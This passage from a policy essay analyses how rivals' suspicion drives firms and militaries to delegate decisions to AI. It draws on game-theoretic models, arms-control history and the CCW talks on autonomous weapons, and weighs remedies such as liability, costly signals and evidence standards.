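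*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for countries to check each other's military AI and suggests sharing models, code, training data and logs for inspection. This would expose far more than reaction times, because an enemy with a copy of a targeting model could test it privately until they found a way to fool it.

Narrower checks can ease the trade-off. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The eventual treaty used a sensor outside a missile factory to check whether departing missiles were of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones. An equivalent for delegation might report only whether each approval had taken longer than an agreed minimum. The rival would learn whether a person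 had time to think, but not how fast the crew could work if it had to.

The danger can also be smaller than officials think. Soviet political leaders eventually concluded that their military was resisting inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. The trade-off is much milder for companies, because an auditor or regulator can look at one lender's records without showing them to another. States have no such authority above them, but an international inspectorate could do some of this checking if both sides trusted it to keep secrets.

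### Cheating that takes no time

Coe and Vaynman's model also shows why a switch is harder to police than a weapons programme. A state that cheats has some chance λ of finishing its new weapon in each period. If it doesn't finish, its rival has a chance τ of noticing the attempt. The state loses *S*, its benefit from the agreement, if the rival finds out. A finished weapon gains it *G* compared with being caught and punished, and each attempt costs *k*. Leaving out the lower value of future gains, an agreement can hold if

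[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. If cheating has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, the rival needs to notice 22% of unfinished attempts. If the chance is 20%, the rival needs to notice 63%. At 30%, even perfect monitoring isn't enough, because cheating succeeds too often before anyone can respond.

Turning on an automatic mode almost always succeeds and takes almost no money or effort. Inspectors can't warn of it in time because there is no half-finished project to find. Coe and Vaynman assume that each period in their model is short compared with the time it takes to arm, which is reasonable for missiles but not for a change of settings. They also assume that everyone knows as soon as a state has its new weapon, but a rival may not learn about delegation until much later.

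If states can cheat instantly, an agreement can hold only if a state gains little from cheating before its rival finds out and responds. That may be true in peacetime, when a ship that switches to automatic mode has no targets. In a crisis, though, a few minutes of faster decisions could win a battle. A check might therefore show that a navy keeps people in control from day to day, but not what it would do on the first day of a war, when its rival cares most.

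Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to regulate how rivals use AI than what AI they have. Inspectors could then look at the effects of actions, although they would often see a violation only after the damage. Delegation is one way of using AI, but the effects of a strike don't always show whether a person or a machine ordered it.

### Pledges on nuclear weapons

Existing promises about human control include almost no way to check that they are kept. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, but they didn't provide for inspections, an exchange of records or any other way to test the pledge. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) cites a report of the agreement and another about an American official urging China and Russia to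 make such a declaration.

The promises that a human would decide also left a lot of room for delegation. The Soviet system Perimeter would arguably have complied, since officers made the final decision. So would software that tells a president that missiles are coming and recommends an immediate response, because the promises don't cover how much the president depends on it.

A pledge lowers suspicion only if a state that has delegated is less likely to make it than one that hasn't. Suppose 90% of states that keep people in control would sign, and 80% of those that don't. A rival's signature would then lower suspicion from 50% to 47%, which is still above the tipping suspicion in the example. The pledge may be more useful inside each government, where an officer who opposes automation can point to the president's promise.

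Technical researchers haven't solved this problem for the United States and China either. *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't cover how each country would verify that the other was enforcing an AI agreement at home, or what would happen after someone detected a violation.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. A group of government experts has drafted possible rules, and the version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over these weapons. Under the draft, states should, among other measures, limit where and for how long the weapons operate and make sure people can switch them off in time.

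The draft encourages states to exchange information about how they review new weapons, but the exchange is voluntary and subject to national security. It also requires states to have effective internal ways to investigate incidents that may have broken the laws of war. The draft doesn't provide for inspections or require any state to show its records to another, so a state could comply fully without its rivals learning how much it has delegated.

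Delegates also disagreed about what human control would require. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey held that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard, and that states shouldn't read them as requiring "constant direct human control". Until states agree on what human control requires, inspectors can't check whether they are maintaining it.

The experts adopted a weakened report in September 2026, and the treaty's members met in Geneva that November to decide what to do next. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to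 both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the second phrase was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the result isn't in dispute.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries at the talks will now try to work out an instrument by 2028 but have not committed to making it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement but admitted that it could be viewed positively or negatively. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

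An agreement without inspections wouldn't be unusual. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Such a treaty can still create a standard that states don't want to be seen breaking, but it would give a government little new evidence about whether its rival is automating in secret. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one member could keep inspections out of the new instrument, even if most members wanted them.

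## What can slow the spiral when the rival cannot be checked?

A firm or military that can't inspect its rival can still change its own reasons for hurrying. In the example of the lender or navy, the level of suspicion that tips either one into delegating early is the gain from waiting (5) divided by the loss from being second (12). Some measures change one of these numbers or penalise early delegation, while others reduce the suspicion itself.

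| Measure | Change in the example | Tipping suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42% |
| Help for late adopters | Loss from being second falls from 12 to 6 | 83% |
| Staged or reversible delegation | Loss from a failure falls from 20 to 10 | 21% |
| Common rule | Delegating early brings an expected penalty of 3 | 67% |
| Costly signal or evidence standard | Only the suspicion changes | 42% |

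### Making it cheaper to be second

If an actor would lose less than 5 by being second, it waits even when it is certain that its rival has delegated. Smaller reductions in that loss can also stop a spiral. In the earlier multiplier-effect chains, cutting the loss from 112 to 82 reduced the share who delegate from 100% to 10%.

A lender could run its software alongside its loan officers without letting the software decide anything, and sign a contract that lets the lender switch over within a month. If a competitor automated first, the lender would then lose customers for a month instead of a year. But a rival who hears about this plan has more reason to expect the lender to delegate soon. A navy may do better to invest in equipment that helps its crews cope with a faster enemy, such as decoys and radio links that resist jamming.

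For nuclear powers, the equivalent is a force that can survive a first strike. A country whose missile submarines are hard to find can wait to confirm a warning, because it could still retaliate after an attack. Viktor Surikov said the Soviets planned to strike first partly because experts doubted that their systems would survive. AI could bring that fear back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* warns that automated systems might find a country's nuclear weapons or command centres, and that in a crisis that country might launch while it still could.

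Among companies, the loss from being second depends on how many customers the first firm keeps. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open-weight AI, which anyone can download and run, because it gives latecomers a cheaper alternative. In their model, the effect could be large. In the earlier example, where the correlation between the two firms' systems was 0.5, the early firm kept 80% of the market and the tipping suspicion was 4%. If the early firm kept only 70% of the market, the tipping suspicion would be about 70%. If it kept 65%, each firm would wait even if it was sure the other was deploying.

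Choi and colleagues also want AI systems to be less alike, a goal that could conflict with support for open-weight models. If both firms built on the same open-weight model and their systems became identical, the tipping suspicion would fall from 70% back to about 20%, even with the smaller head start.

### Making failure cheaper

A lender can limit the damage from a bad system by automating a few small loans first, keeping enough staff to take over again, and letting the software's authority expire unless a manager renews it. Choi and colleagues cite a model by Acemoglu and Lensman in which society does best to adopt a risky technology slowly at first, then faster as people learn about the risks.

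But halving the loss from a failure also halves the gain from waiting, so the actor delegates at a lower level of suspicion. The table shows how much it then expects to lose from failures.

| Suspicion | Failure loses 20 | Failure loses 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Waits, expects to lose 1 | Waits, expects to lose 0.5 |
| 30% | Waits, expects to lose 1 | Delegates, expects to lose 3 |
| 60% | Delegates, expects to lose 6 | Delegates, expects to lose 3 |

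Making failures less harmful helps actors that would have waited anyway and those that would have delegated anyway. But it triples the expected damage for an actor in between, which delegates only because failures are less harmful, much as safer technology can lead people to take more risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* likewise finds that safety improvements are more likely to reduce the overall danger between bitter enemies than between mild rivals, who may have been holding back.

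A staged programme can avoid this if it also helps the actor keep up with its rival. If automating some loans halved the loss from being second as well, the tipping level of suspicion would return to 42%.

Reversible delegation can also be hard to reverse in practice. A navy that switches off its automatic mode while its rival's stays on becomes the slower side, so the fear that made it delegate also discourages it from going back. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms still race even though they can withdraw an unsafe system after one period.

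### Rules that bind everyone

Liability makes failure more expensive for whoever causes it, without making it worse for the victims. A lender that had to compensate borrowers would have more reason to wait before delegating to AI. So it makes sense to combine staged delegation, which limits the damage, with liability, which makes the lender pay for more of it.

Making a firm pay for all the harm from an unsafe system could make it too cautious, because it collects only part of the benefits from a safe one. Choi and colleagues find that the firm's share of the harm should equal its share of the benefits. If customers gain as much from a safe system as the firm earns, the firm should pay for half the damage from an unsafe one. This aligns the firms' combined interests with society's, but each firm may still want a head start over the other.

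A law can address the head start directly by making every lender test its software for a year. Both lenders in the example would gain, since each does better if both wait. They don't have to trust each other, as long as they expect the regulator to catch and fine cheats. A 30% chance of a fine of 10 is an expected penalty of 3, which raises the tipping suspicion to 67%. With an expected penalty above 7, a lender would wait even if it knew that its rival was breaking the law. Each lender also has less reason to suspect its rival, because the rival faces the same penalty.

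A compulsory testing period is worth having only if the tests are informative. Choi and colleagues find that when tests are poor, firms may already deploy too little, and a longer wait would make this worse. They also describe a proposal by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles to regulate experiments and public release as separate stages. In that proposal's model, a simple tax on risk doesn't work well because the regulator can't observe what developers believe about the danger.

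States have no regulator above them that can fine them for cheating. A government can bind its own companies and armed forces, but it then worries about falling behind countries without such rules. Choi and colleagues think this competition makes regulation difficult. They point out that the Trump administration's AI plan prioritized removing "red tape", and that the European Commission proposed delaying parts of its AI Act until 2027. Domestic rules may still reassure a foreign rival, but only if the rival believes the government enforces them on its own military.

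### Restraint that is too expensive to fake

An aggressive state can promise restraint as easily as a peaceful one. A *costly signal* is more convincing because it has drawbacks that a peaceful state would accept but an aggressive one would not. Kydd (2000) argued that such signals can build trust if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) explains why restraint might be a credible sign of benign intent. In Kydd's model, two players meet twice, and each is either benign, with the preferences of the stag hunt, or hostile, with those of the prisoner's dilemma. Both types risk the same loss by holding back in the first round, but a hostile player also gives up the chance to exploit its rival, so it has less reason to hold back.

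The first round has to matter enough that hostile players won't hold back just to exploit their rivals in the second, but not so much that benign players don't dare to hold back. With the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes used, and a one in three chance that the other player is benign, the signal works if the first round is worth between 0.67 and 2 times as much as the second. If the chance is one in ten, the range shrinks to between 0.20 and 0.25. Kydd is right that there is always some range that works, but two very suspicious rivals could easily miss it.

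Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them students. As predicted, pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round had moderate stakes. But when players began with a one in three chance of facing a benign partner, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate, even at moderate stakes. Signals therefore seem to work worst when distrust is greatest and rivals need them most.

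In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 soldiers without asking for anything in return. It would also withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe and disband them. The six divisions made up more than 40% of the Soviet tank divisions there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*. A state planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks much more than one that only wanted to defend itself.

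American officials were slow to believe him. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that two weeks earlier, US intelligence agencies had expected the Soviets to prefer mutual cuts, and thought they might pass off a reorganisation as a reduction. The Los Angeles Times' *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin 'Gift' of Troop Cut* (1988) reported that Defense Department officials were sceptical and that some military sources feared the "gift" would make NATO complacent. Brent Scowcroft, the next national security adviser, later wrote that Gorbachev had created optimism "with a largely rhetorical flourish". The National Security Archive thinks this suspicion delayed large arms reductions by at least a year.

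By April 1990 the cuts had fundamentally weakened the Soviet military, according to a summary of the National Intelligence Council's *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact Soviet Union* (1990). Communist governments had also fallen across Eastern Europe by then, so the cuts were not the only evidence of Soviet intentions. Gorbachev also needed to save money, and a hostile leader in his position might have made some of the same cuts. But he took a political risk by making them, because his military disliked the plan, and its frustration contributed to the attempted coup against him in 1991. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on nine Soviet attempts at reassurance, argues that American officials believed such signals when Soviet leaders made themselves politically vulnerable at home.

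To reassure a rival that it won't delegate decisions to AI, a navy would have to do something that hurts it much more if it secretly plans to delegate. Hiring extra officers to review decisions wouldn't be enough, because the navy could still switch to automatic mode in a war. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, find the same problem when they ask how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from calming its rivals, so it would willingly make any sacrifice that doesn't depend on what it does later.

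A better signal would be rebuilding some weapons so they physically can't fire without a person. A navy could buy drones that work only through a cable to a pilot, or launchers that need a sailor to turn a key for every shot. Reversing this would require a refit that might take months, much longer than a software change. Kydd's model suggests starting with weapons of middling importance. Even a peaceful navy might find it too dangerous to slow down its missile defences, and slowing down a few supply drones would prove very little.

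A lender could promise to compensate any customer whose application no officer had reviewed. The promise would cost little for a lender that used its officers, but one that automated everything would owe every customer money. Patell and Guest suggest something similar for states, which could place assets in escrow with a third party and lose them if they broke a commitment.

Someone would still have to find out that the state had broken its word, but the evidence could arrive late. A whistleblower who comes forward after three years is too late to warn anyone, but could still cost the state its deposit. The main difficulty is making the deposit large enough, since losing money would not deter any state if delegation won it a war. Patell and Guest add that a country's leaders and their aims can change, so even an honest signal may not stay true for long.

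### Asking for evidence about the rival

An organisation can also examine its own suspicion. When someone cites a rival's conduct as a reason to delegate, the organisation could require them to write down the probability that the rival has delegated and the evidence for that figure. Decision-makers could then compare the figure with an estimate of the tipping suspicion. OpenAI's clause about careless rivals requires confirmation but not a probability, and the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy requires neither.

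Officials' unaided judgements could be much more accurate. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed about 63,000 estimates by 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time.

The officials in Friedman's study were also too ready to believe whatever a question suggested. Friedman asked some how likely a statement was and others how likely its opposite was, and the average answers added up to 110% instead of 100%. An organisation could therefore ask one group of analysts whether the rival has delegated to AI and another whether people are still in control.

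Correcting for overconfidence wouldn't always change the decision. If Friedman's figures applied to suspicion of a rival, an actor reporting 90% suspicion should lower it to 57%, and one reporting 10% should raise it to 32%. If actors delegate when their suspicion exceeds 42%, the first would still delegate and the second would still wait. But if help for late adopters had raised that threshold to 83%, the correction would persuade the first actor to wait. Evidence standards therefore work best together with measures that reduce the disadvantage of adopting second.

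Friedman found that a two-minute briefing on overconfidence made officials more accurate, lowering their average error score from 0.291 to 0.274. They would still have done better by answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.250. His surveys measured quick intuitions about world affairs in general, and careful analysis can produce different mistakes. He cites Mandel and Barnes's study of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts, which found underconfidence. He also cites Miller's study of 199 American intelligence judgements about nuclear proliferation, which found overconfidence at first but improvement over time.

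Asking for a numerical probability has mixed effects. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information. But when they had to produce the numbers themselves, they became more overconfident, especially those who were already the least accurate. It may therefore be better if trained analysts estimate the probability, rather than the commander or executive who wants to delegate to AI.

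Analysts need to describe their evidence separately, because the same probability can rest on a lot of information or almost none. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes how likely a judgement is to be true from how confident analysts are in making it. A navy that says 50% because it knows nothing might learn a great deal from another month of intelligence work, but it probably wouldn't if it had reached that figure after years of close observation.

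More elaborate procedures don't necessarily help. Intelligence agencies teach a technique called the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts compare each piece of evidence with several possible explanations. Dhami and colleagues (2019) note that there is little evidence on whether such techniques work. In a test with 50 British analysts, those who used it estimated probabilities no more accurately than those who didn't. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across all 50 analysts removed 61% of the error.

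An evidence standard should also put a time limit on suspicions. If the Manhattan Project had needed new evidence about Germany every six months, its leaders would have had to find another justification after the discovery in Strasbourg. A navy that switches to automatic mode because it suspects a rival has done the same could set a similar deadline and return control to its crews if no one had produced new evidence by then.
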